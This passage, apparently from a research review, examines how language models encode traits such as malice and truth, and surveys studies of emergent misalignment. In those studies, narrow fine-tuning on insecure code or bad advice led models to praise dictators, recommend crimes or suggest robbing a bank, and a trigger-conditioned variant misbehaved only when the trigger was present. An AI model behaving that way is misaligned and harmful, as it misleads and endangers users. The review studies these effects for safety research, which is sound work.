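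At ρ = 1, knowing the hidden bit does not improve prediction, yet the simplest model still developed a truth direction as a side effect of how it stored facts. Finding such a direction therefore does not prove that training produced it because it improved prediction.

### Checks on language and on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. Transformers with two to nine layers again memorised the facts first and only later separated true from false. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment did not test whether one direction separates true from false across several kinds of fact.

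They also tested Llama 3 8B, a far larger model trained on ordinary text, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct answer when the statement followed false sentences than when it followed true ones. A probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Steering towards "true" at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The theory predicts these results, but they would also follow if Llama computed truth in an entirely different way.

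Pythia-6.9B allows a closer test because its developers saved copies of the model throughout training. The researchers measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe detected whether the preceding sentences were true (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
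| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the two phases overlap much more than in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout its training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. A large model has other components that could compare a claim with a memorised fact, so the small model's mechanism is best seen as one way to produce a truth direction. The researchers call it "*one*, and probably not a unique, mechanism".

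### From truth to malice

The mechanism for truth depends on having a memorised answer to compare with the text, and there is no equivalent for malice. If someone tells a stranger that a frozen lake is safe to cross, a model might detect that the claim is false, but it would need evidence about what the writer knows and wants to tell whether the writer is malicious or just mistaken. Other malicious text, such as a threat, may contain no false claims. The theory of cancelling slots therefore does little to explain how a model would represent malice.

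The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues is a better guide because its setup doesn't depend on truth. The two readings of an operator could be replaced by a kind reply and a cruel one. A model trained on those replies should learn a general cruelty variable if agents who are cruel in some situations tend to be cruel in others, but not otherwise. Experiments with artificial writers can't show whether human writers are consistent enough for a model to learn such a variable. Answering that requires examining the training text.

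Real people's traits are partly correlated. Someone who is truthful about one subject is more likely, though not certain, to be truthful about another. It is not clear how strong such a correlation has to be before a model shares a variable between traits. Researchers could test this by giving artificial writers twenty behaviours, raising the correlation between them step by step, and checking at what point, if any, a model trained on their writing starts to use fewer than twenty dimensions. They could then repeat the experiment with larger models to see whether extra capacity makes the shared variable split into separate ones.

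## How traits are arranged inside trained language models

Experiments with artificial writers show what kind of text would lead a model to learn a general cruelty variable, but not whether human text is like that. Researchers can test this more directly by taking a model trained on human text, finding a direction for each of many traits, and measuring how the directions relate to one another. These studies usually find that a few dimensions account for most of the variation. How much this reveals about the model depends on how the researchers found the directions.

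### Extracting and checking a persona vector

Most of these studies use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for post-trained models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method to base models. For malice, they wrote five versions of a description of a man called Alex who wants to make people suffer, and five of a description in which he wants to help them. After each description, the model continues one of 20 unfinished sentences, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

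A second language model scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for malice and for coherence, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or out of character. The persona vector is the average residual stream for the malicious Alex minus the average for the kind one. To test the vector, the researchers use it to steer the first model on 20 new sentences, and the second model scores the resulting text. They also test random and shuffled vectors as controls.

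The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of text. If the malicious continuations also tend to be shorter or contain more dialogue, the persona vector will include those differences.

Researchers can't use steering to check every vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two post-trained models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on 53 traits. Both models already showed some traits so strongly that steering added little. These included empathy and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. When a model already scores near the top of the scale for empathy, steering it further reveals little about whether the vector represents empathy.

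The method failed differently for evil in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write the evil examples, so there was nothing to average. But a vector from a fine-tuned copy brought out the trait in the original model, so a failed extraction does not show that a direction is missing.

Geng and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied scales with two opposite ends, 54 of which had one clearly harmful end. When the prompt named only the trait, the model gave too few usable responses at the harmful end of 18 of these scales, but it gave enough on all 54 when the prompt also named a fictional character known for the trait. Researchers who study only the traits a post-trained model will readily act out may therefore miss the ones that matter most for safety.

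### How many dimensions traits take up

Geng and colleagues, who measured the most traits, found a correlation of 0.77 between their 385 trait directions and human ratings of fictional characters. Synonyms could account for part of this match. If raters treat "joyful" and "cheery" as nearly the same trait, a model can match them just by encoding that the words have similar meanings. The researchers therefore grouped scales whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and excluded every pair within a group. Across the remaining 79% of pairs, the correlation was 0.71.

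Agreement was highest for scales with obvious effects on behaviour, such as empath versus psychopath (0.92), and close to zero for some that describe character poorly, such as Coke versus Pepsi (0.10).

They then ran principal component analysis on the 385 directions. The first component, which runs from knowledgeable and precise to ignorant and vague, accounted for 37% of the variance. The second, which runs from kind and friendly to cruel and unfriendly, accounted for 22%. These two components are the competence and warmth axes mentioned earlier. If the directions had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for about 0.26%.

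The other 41% of the variance is spread thinly, and it takes 21 components to reach 90%. When the researchers removed the first component from every direction, the correlation with human ratings fell only to 0.61, so the smaller components also track those ratings. Two numbers therefore give a useful but rough summary of the model's trait directions.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues extracted persona vectors for 240 traits and, separately, vectors for 275 roles, such as a hermit or an engineer, from three other post-trained models. They found that few dimensions account for 70% of the variance, and the table gives the numbers.

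| Model | Traits | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 19 |

If the 240 trait vectors had been unrelated and equally long, explaining 70% of their variance would have taken 168 dimensions. Roles needed more dimensions than traits in two of the models, perhaps because a role combines a personality with knowledge, circumstances and a way of speaking.

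The axes depend on the model and the list of traits. In Gemma and Qwen, the leading trait component runs from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic and supportive to flippant and bitter. Neither axis is simply warmth or competence. The next component in Qwen and Llama separates literal-minded traits from artistic ones. The finding that there are few dimensions has therefore held up better across studies than any description of them.

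The number of dimensions found also depends on which traits are tested. Lu and colleagues used a language model to help draw up their list, which includes similar traits such as "calm", "methodical", "moderate" and "conscientious". A list with many similar traits needs few dimensions, however a model stores them. Geng and colleagues excluded near-synonyms when they compared the model with human ratings, but their figure of 59% for the first two components covers all 385 scales, including the near-synonyms.

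A component's share of variance does not show how much it matters for behaviour. A direction specific to malice could fall within the 30% of variance that these counts leave out and still determine whether a model harms someone. On ordinary chat responses, the components of role space explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in the three models' activations. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the responses' topics and wording.

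### Values on a circle

Warmth and competence are not quite values, since a warm person may favour almost any cause. Two studies tested values directly, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people), are close together, and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, are far apart. A perfect circle takes up only two dimensions, however many values are on it.

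*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts two vectors for each of ten values, one from text in which the model expresses the value unprompted and one from text in which a prompt asks for it. It then separates what each pair shares from how it differs. Two components account for 72.5% of the variance in the shared parts, compared with about 22% for unrelated vectors, and the values fall into groups that fit Schwartz's circular model of human values. The differences between the vectors do not show this circular pattern.

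In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used 20 values, each 18° from the next. The theory then predicts the similarity between any two of them:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them around the circle)

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, vectors made by subtracting average activations had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these predictions. A variant that first breaks the activations into separate features reached 0.51. So the circle is present but accounts for only part of how the values are arranged.

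The researchers also tested vectors optimised to produce a desired output. These steered about as well, but their correlations with the theory were 0.12 or lower. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about how a model arranges its values, because a vector can change one value without reflecting its relation to the others. The vectors that fitted the circle better had more predictable side effects. Steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones.

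### How much of the arrangement comes from pretraining

The trait counts above come from post-trained models, so they don't show what pretraining alone produces. Lu and colleagues checked this for Gemma by running its base version on the responses the post-trained version wrote in each role. The three leading components were nearly the same in both versions, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

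However, both versions were processing the same text, and the post-trained version had generated the hermit's and the engineer's speech in it. The result shows that the base model represents the differences between such characters in much the same way, but not that characters in its own text would vary along the same axes. Steering provides some separate evidence. Steering base models towards the Assistant end of the leading role axis mainly made their text favour helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, over spiritual ones. The axis therefore affects a model's writing even before the model is trained to be the Assistant.

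Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided borrowed text by having each pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B write its own examples. The persona vectors that appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining could steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with their final form was only about 0.3. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity very close to zero, so the early and final vectors are clearly related, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction.

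The four traits in the study developed at different speeds. The malice vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because malice is common online and simple to portray, whereas humour requires skills that the base model was still learning. This would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that models represent common facts more linearly than rare ones. The vectors might also have existed before anyone could detect them, since the method works only once a model can write coherently in character.

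Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness vector, and preference optimisation later weakened the effects of the malice and sycophancy vectors. The vectors still steered the model afterwards, so post-training seems to have made the traits harder to bring out but left their directions in the model.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave mostly similar results. Persona vectors were present at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and most of them transferred to the finished assistant. But malice vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it. Early transfer is therefore less certain for malice, probably the trait of most concern for safety, than for the other traits. Four traits are also too few to show whether pretraining compresses hundreds of traits into a few dimensions.

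The value vectors are better evidence on that point. With the best method, their arrangement had a correlation of 0.51 with Schwartz's circle in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. At least for values, the arrangement seems to come from pretraining, and post-training partly disrupts it.

### Evidence that traits are separate

Other methods find traits that are nearly independent. *Personality Latents* summarises each person as a list of 128 numbers, which an optimiser adjusts until a frozen language model predicts that person's posts well. The probe directions for the four Myers-Briggs axes, such as introversion versus extraversion, had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.105. Random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.07, so the trait directions were almost perpendicular.

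None of the ten directions along which people differed most correlated significantly with a Myers-Briggs axis after correction for multiple tests, although the strongest of the 40 correlations was 0.39, which isn't negligible. The top three directions held only 22.6% of the variance, far less than in the studies of persona vectors.

This is evidence against a compact description of authors, because the text came from real people rather than a model playing roles. But the 128 numbers were trained as an input to the language model, so they need not resemble what the model computes when it reads a stranger's post. They also have to capture anything that makes the posts easier to predict, including a person's favourite topics. And the Myers-Briggs scheme was designed to have four distinct axes, so heavy overlap between them would be surprising.

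*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The answers gave each character a score on each of the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. Frising and Balcells then used linear regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted each trait's scores. The five directions were nearly perpendicular to one another and to the directions along which the activations varied most.

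The directions could pick out adjectives associated with each trait, but their effect on behaviour was weaker. Although steering changed which statements the model chose from a list to describe itself, it had limited influence on open-ended writing.

### Why two methods can disagree about the same model

These results may conflict with the persona vector studies less than they seem to, because subtracting averages and fitting a regression measure different things. Suppose a model stores kindness and honesty along two perpendicular directions, and the two traits, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of ρ across the people described in the text it processes.

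Someone who is one unit kinder than average will typically be ρ units more honest. Subtracting the average for unkind people from the average for kind people therefore gives a vector proportional to (1, ρ), where the first number is the kindness part and the second is the honesty part. Doing the same for honesty gives (ρ, 1). The cosine similarity between these vectors is:

2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

If ρ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.8, and the two traits appear to share most of a direction. A regression that predicts kindness from the activations gives the honesty component zero weight, because the kindness component is enough to predict kindness. The regression direction is therefore (1, 0) for kindness and, by the same reasoning, (0, 1) for honesty, and their similarity is zero.

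The same model can therefore look compact when studied with persona vectors but not with regression. Similar persona vectors for kindness and honesty show that the model portrays kind people as honest, which supports the claim that traits occur together, but not that it stores both traits in one variable. If it did, regression would find the same direction for both, so the perpendicular directions in Llama are evidence that the model stores the Big Five traits separately.

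However, Frising and Balcells weakened that evidence by averaging the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting the regression. Ten questions with five possible answers each give at most 41 different scores, so the regression had at most 41 data points. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 numbers, so many directions would fit those points perfectly. Such a regression also fits accidental differences between characters, which tends to make the directions for different traits look unrelated.

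Conversely, in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) subtracted averages for the same five traits and concluded that the traits share a subspace with few dimensions. But five vectors cannot span more than five dimensions, so this result is little evidence that hundreds of traits would fit into as few.

The principal components also describe different things. Geng and colleagues and Lu and colleagues analysed a set of trait vectors, so their components show how traits relate to one another. The leading components in *Personality Latents* show how people differ, whether or not those differences involve personality. Traits could vary along a few dimensions even if writers differ mostly in subject matter.

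Steering with two persona vectors at once is another way to test whether traits are independent. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proves that if two vectors point in partly opposite directions, no amount of the second vector lets a model fully express both traits. The proof assumes that small changes along a vector change the trait in proportion. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Some pairs cancelled each other out, but never when the model already showed one of the traits without steering. At least some persona vectors therefore interfere with one another.

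### What the prompts build in

Contrasting prompts may reduce the number of dimensions the analysis finds. A model might give the same generic performance of an unpleasant person whether it is told to be petty or bitter. The analysis would then count the kinds of performance the model gives, even if the model can recognise much finer differences in other people's writing. The judge may make this worse by discarding responses that express a trait only moderately, because the exaggerated responses that remain are probably more alike than moderate ones would be.

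To guard against this, Geng and colleagues asked for scenarios in which the chosen trait would be the main reason people respond differently, and they extracted each direction several times using different fictional characters. Directions for the same trait had a typical similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from randomly chosen pairs of traits, so the model was not portraying every trait in the same way.

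The choice of characters creates another problem. For each scale, the prompts used the five characters that human raters scored highest and the five they scored lowest. If raters consider the same characters kind and honest, the prompts for both traits will share many characters, and the two directions will be similar for that reason alone. The prompts may therefore have introduced some of the human pattern into the model's directions.

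Comparing three kinds of prompt suggests how large this effect might be. Leaving out the characters' names lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.775 to 0.635, while prompts with only a character's name and no mention of the trait gave 0.707. The figure without names, 0.635, is the safest estimate because raters had no part in choosing what those prompts said. It is still high, so the choice of characters can't explain most of the match.

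Post-training may also have made the arrangement look simpler. Geng and colleagues' first component runs from factual, diligent and precise, which developers train assistants to be, to exaggerating, lazy and vague. Lu and colleagues' leading trait component likewise separates qualities we expect in the Assistant from ones we expect its training to discourage. To express a discouraged trait, a post-trained model must move away from its usual persona, which could give many trait vectors a shared component. The apparent general dimension of competence might therefore partly measure distance from the Assistant.

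Post-training probably doesn't fully explain this dimension, since psychologists found a similar one in human judgements in 1968. Repeating the measurement on a base model, using text the model wrote itself, would show how much of the dimension remains without post-training.

Even for a single trait, the direction depends on the kind of text used to extract it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted malice vectors from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories, and the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. If each vector consisted of a shared part, equally long in all three, and a perpendicular part specific to its kind of text, the shared part would account for less than half of the vector's squared length.

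The vectors also produced different kinds of malice. The one from descriptions led to more cruelty motivated by wounded pride, while the one from dialogues led to more harm done in the name of an ideal.

Nearly every vector still worked on the other kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was small and could be due to chance. On average, the vectors from the three kinds of text raised the malice score from about 2 out of 100 to between 11 and 14. The model's representations of malice therefore share something across kinds of writing, but no single extracted vector represents it cleanly. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that steering vectors are not uniquely determined. For example, if later layers don't use some part of the residual stream, adding any amount of that part to a vector doesn't change its effect.

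### Reading characters from their own words

Geng and colleagues tested whether the arrangement exists only in the model's role-playing, in which case the trait directions should fail on text by someone else. They took lines of dialogue from Wikiquote for 256 fictional characters whose names they had not used to extract the directions. For each character, they ran the lines through Qwen and measured how well its average activations matched each of the 385 trait directions. They then compared the resulting personality profile with human ratings of the same character.

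The median correlation was 0.33 across all scales and 0.40 on the 195 scales where the model agreed best with human raters overall. About 95% of characters had a positive correlation on the full set of scales. The lines contained almost no trait words, so the model could not have succeeded just by recognising those words.

However, these correlations might not show that the model can tell characters apart. Most popular characters are probably rated more brave than cowardly and more interesting than dull, so a method that gave every character the same typical profile could also produce positive correlations. The researchers estimated the chance level by shuffling the traits, which breaks up any typical profile, so their baseline doesn't rule this out. Comparing each character's lines with other characters' ratings would show how much of the match is specific to that character.

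For about 7% of characters, the correlation on the 195 best scales was negative. Little John, the companion of Robin Hood, speaks bluntly, and the model's profile described him as cold and self-interested, whereas people rate him as warm. Aladdin seemed studious and disciplined because of his clever talk. Geng and colleagues conclude that the directions measure the personality that comes across in a character's speech, which may differ from how the character acts.

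This matters for detecting dishonesty or malice, because confidence tricksters who write warm and polite emails would probably appear kind on these directions.

### People, or descriptions of people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether correlations between trait ratings describe people or only how we think about people. They call our expectations about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues used people's judgements about trait words to find one axis running from good to bad social qualities and another from good to bad intellectual ones. Nobody was rating an actual person, so these axes must reflect what people believe about traits in general.

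Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade's 1980 systematic distortion hypothesis holds that when we rate someone from memory, we fill the gaps with traits similar in meaning to those we remember. If we remember that a colleague was friendly, we may also recall her as generous, whether or not she was. The correlation between ratings of the two traits would then come partly from the similarity in meaning between "friendly" and "generous".

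They compared ratings made from memory with records that observers made while watching people behave. The correlations in the ratings resembled judgements of how similar the trait words were more than they resembled the correlations in the records. Critics replied that such records are noisy, which weakens any correlations in them.

A language model could have learned its arrangement of traits from facts about people or from stereotypes. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.75 between a model's vectors for calm and dependable, and 0.64 between those for outgoing and careless. It attributes both similarities to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text. The link between outgoing and careless looks more like a stereotype than a fact about people. In self-report questionnaires, extraversion and conscientiousness usually have a weak positive correlation, so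 outgoing people tend to describe themselves as slightly more careful than others.

Geng and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they compare the model with impressions of fictional characters, most of whom were created by writers with an implicit personality theory of their own. They suggest that any system learning well from human language would arrive at a similar arrangement, though they tested only one model. Their suggestion seems plausible for character variables, since a model that predicts novels has to learn the novelists' impressions of people, whether or not those impressions are accurate.

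Author variables differ from character variables because real people also reveal their character through what they write, regardless of what others think of them. Suppose a retired surgeon posts curt but excellent advice on a health forum. In a story, a curt doctor might well turn out to be uncaring and careless. If curt posters on real forums tend to be accurate, a model that applied the fictional pattern to them would predict their posts badly. Pretraining should therefore teach the model to treat the two cases differently, perhaps by using separate directions or by taking the kind of text into account.

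Most of the persona vector studies had a model act out a trait, so they measured how it portrays characters. *Personality Latents* comes closer to measuring authors and finds less overlap between traits, but it differs from the other studies in too many ways for a fair comparison. A better test would extract directions for the same traits from one base model twice, once using fiction and once using posts by people whose personalities researchers had measured separately. If kindness and honesty shared a direction in the fiction but not in the posts, the compact arrangement would mainly reflect how people describe one another.

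*Where is the Mind?* cites another kind of evidence, which is that the vectors for different traits shift together when developers fine-tune a model. A shared direction could cause this, but so could fine-tuning examples that show several traits at once. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to deliberately change the training text and measure which traits shift.

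## What happens to traits when the training text is changed

If a model uses one variable for bad character in every topic, training it on bad behaviour in one topic should change its behaviour in the others. Researchers can test this by changing the training text. Most experiments fine-tune a finished assistant on a few thousand examples, because pretraining a new model costs far more. A few experiments change the pretraining text instead.

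### Insecure code, with and without a good reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes the users hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This was the original demonstration of emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had preregistered.

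Training on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the team kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it as material for a security course.

Bayes' rule can explain the difference. Suppose a malicious programmer puts a security hole in 60% of programs and a helpful one in 5%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 12. But if a teacher asks for code with a security hole, a helpful programmer supplies it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. In what Nadaf calls the inference account, fine-tuning examples are evidence about who is speaking, and the model uses its estimate of the speaker on every topic.

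In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) recounts that the model later gave misaligned answers on other topics, but only when the trigger was present.

### The features that fine-tuning strengthens

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on 6,000 wrong answers in any of eight fields other than code, such as law, health or car maintenance, also produced emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

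To find the cause of the misaligned answers, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. They then picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that gave the strongest control over misaligned answers.

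The most powerful of these is the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so it looks more like a character variable than an author variable. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model write like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misaligned answers. In the main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. It rose even when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, too few to produce any misaligned answers on the test questions.

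The other nine features are a problem for the idea of a single malice variable. Several respond to sarcasm, including long passages of joke advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. This fits the inference account well, since someone who tells you never to see a doctor is more likely to be joking than someone who gets a technical detail wrong, but it implies the model distinguishes several kinds of bad adviser.

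Wang and colleagues also found that the effect is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Fine-tuning it on a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

A literal use of Bayes' rule does not easily explain this, because it gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. For 120 good answers to cancel 6,000 bad ones, each good answer would have to shift the log odds 50 times as much as each bad one. In the example above, a secure answer is the weaker evidence, because it divides the odds of malice by only 2.4. Fine-tuning therefore does not simply add up evidence. Once a model assigns high probability to insecure code, further examples of it probably change the model very little, and a few surprising examples can then change it back.

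### Tracing the features to web pages

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers. The researchers chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About a fifth of these could produce misaligned answers through steering alone, while randomly chosen features almost never could. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, well above the rate after fine-tuning.

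They then ran one million web documents through the models to see which ones activated these features most. Many of the top documents described villains, abuse or domination. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from another model's training collection. The results therefore show what kind of text activates the features, but can't identify the pages the models learned them from.

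Training an assistant on such pages did not make it misaligned, even though the pages may teach a model what a bad character is like. Even after Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the pages and paired each with a suitable request, misaligned answers never exceeded 5%, and the models often became incoherent. Training on new question-and-answer pairs, which a language model wrote using the pages as inspiration, produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, with little incoherence. Pairs inspired by random pages had a weaker effect (4% compared with 10% in one matched test on Gemma 3), so the subject matter contributed as well as the question-and-answer format.

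The inference account may explain this. A fan page about a villain is weak evidence that its writer is villainous, just as Martin's lie to his wife was weak evidence about the novelist's honesty. A harmful answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant instead of teaching a new one. However, the incoherence may mean that the models learned little from the human-written pages.

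### Removing a shared subspace during training

Both studies identified features by comparing models after harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf instead looked for a shared representation of character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training, then tested whether emergent misalignment depended on it.

Ordinary persona vectors are computed by comparing different texts, but Nadaf used the same text twice. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then read that response once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as carefully cautious. Since the words of the response were identical, any difference in the residual stream came from what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four main directions of difference in each, which gave each domain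 a four-dimensional subspace out of 5,120 dimensions.

To compare two of these subspaces, Nadaf used a measure that amounts to:

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + cos² θ₃ + cos² θ₄) / 4

The θs are the angles between matching directions in the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and averages 0.0008 for random ones. It averaged 0.51 between domains, so the subspaces were typically about 45° apart. The model therefore represents recklessness partly in the same way across the four domains and partly in ways specific to each. Subspaces for formal versus casual style overlapped even more (0.80), so a high overlap is not unique to character. But the shared character subspace was mostly separate from the shared style subspace, with an overlap of 0.18.

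Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in one domain while removing the shared subspace from the residual stream at every step. The table compares this with the other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, removing the shared subspace throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, removing a random subspace of equal size | 27.5% |
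| No fine-tuning, adding the shared subspace with increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, adding a random vector of equal length | 0.0% |

This is the most direct test so far of whether the effect depends on a shared variable, and the controls show that removing a few random dimensions does not prevent it. The subspace overlaps with the direction that represents the Assistant, so removing it might have prevented the effect just by damaging the Assistant persona. But when Nadaf kept the overlapping part and removed the rest, the rate was still zero.

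However, the result has a serious weakness, because the model also stopped giving bad advice in the domain it had been trained on. Its score for following the narrow lesson fell from 0.90 to 0. If the model never learned the lesson, it could not generalize it, so every explanation of emergent misalignment would predict no misalignment in other domains. Nadaf points out that the experiment cannot distinguish between removing a tendency to misbehave and removing the ability to represent a bad character at all.

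Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misaligned answers, so the model can also produce them without it. Nadaf cites other attempts to block the trait during training, in which the model learned to represent it along different directions. A trait can therefore have a compact representation that the model normally uses but does not entirely depend on.

Further measurements give mixed support for the inference account. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as teaching material. The insecure version pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers on 69% of groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both. A first step on harmless conversation pushed in the same direction more consistently than either. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave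 misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the contrast that first suggested the inference account.

Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad advice across four domains. The inference account predicts that this will have a larger effect than the same amount in one domain, because ignorance of medicine could explain bad advice about medicine alone, while bad advice about everything suggests bad character. The probability of misaligned answers rose by more than the separate domains could explain, but this excess was only about a tenth of the total increase. The share of misaligned answers was 27% for the four-domain mixture and 15% on average for single domains, a difference that could be due to chance. One two-domain mixture reached 41%.

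All of this comes from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained, so the shared subspace could have come from post-training instead of pretraining. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable missing measurement.

### Explaining the bad behaviour away

One added sentence can have the same effect as the classroom framing. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. When tested without the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave almost no misaligned answers. On the inference account, the instruction explains the insecure code, so the code is no longer evidence about how the Assistant behaves without that instruction.

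An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that left them out did not, so the instruction's meaning mattered. In a separate experiment, the researchers first taught a Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters with the instruction "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals but picked up much less of the habit of answering in Spanish, about as little as if the instruction had mentioned Spanish directly. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

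Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not cause it, and the instruction about malice reduced it. They suggest that the model treats the odd answers as signs of bad intent. That inference would be sound only if people with strange tastes were morally worse than average in the pretraining text. Fictional villains may fit this pattern, but the researchers did not measure it.

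Inoculation also has an explanation that involves no inference about speakers. Training raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If an instruction raises p from 0.05 to 0.90, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.10, so the model changes much less. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which unsurprising examples put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, but because the second could also account for the success of inoculation, that success is not strong evidence that the model has revised an estimate of who is speaking.

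### Rival explanations

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after the same narrow fine-tuning. The main cause therefore cannot be the loss of earlier safety training, which is the explanation *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes. That loss might still contribute in other settings. When Wang's team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

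Another explanation is spillover between neighbouring features, which would not require the model to infer anything about a speaker. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so many of their directions overlap. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the residual stream 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlap produces emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues summarise the result as showing that training data is more likely to cause the effect if its features lie close to toxic ones.

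The control with educational code counts against the simplest version of this idea. Both datasets contain the same insecure code, so spillover from the code itself should be about the same. The difference in results would have to come from the requests, or from how they change the model's representation of the code. In Nadaf's measurement of the first training step, most of the push towards misaligned answers did not depend on intent but a small part did, which suggests that spillover and intent may both contribute.

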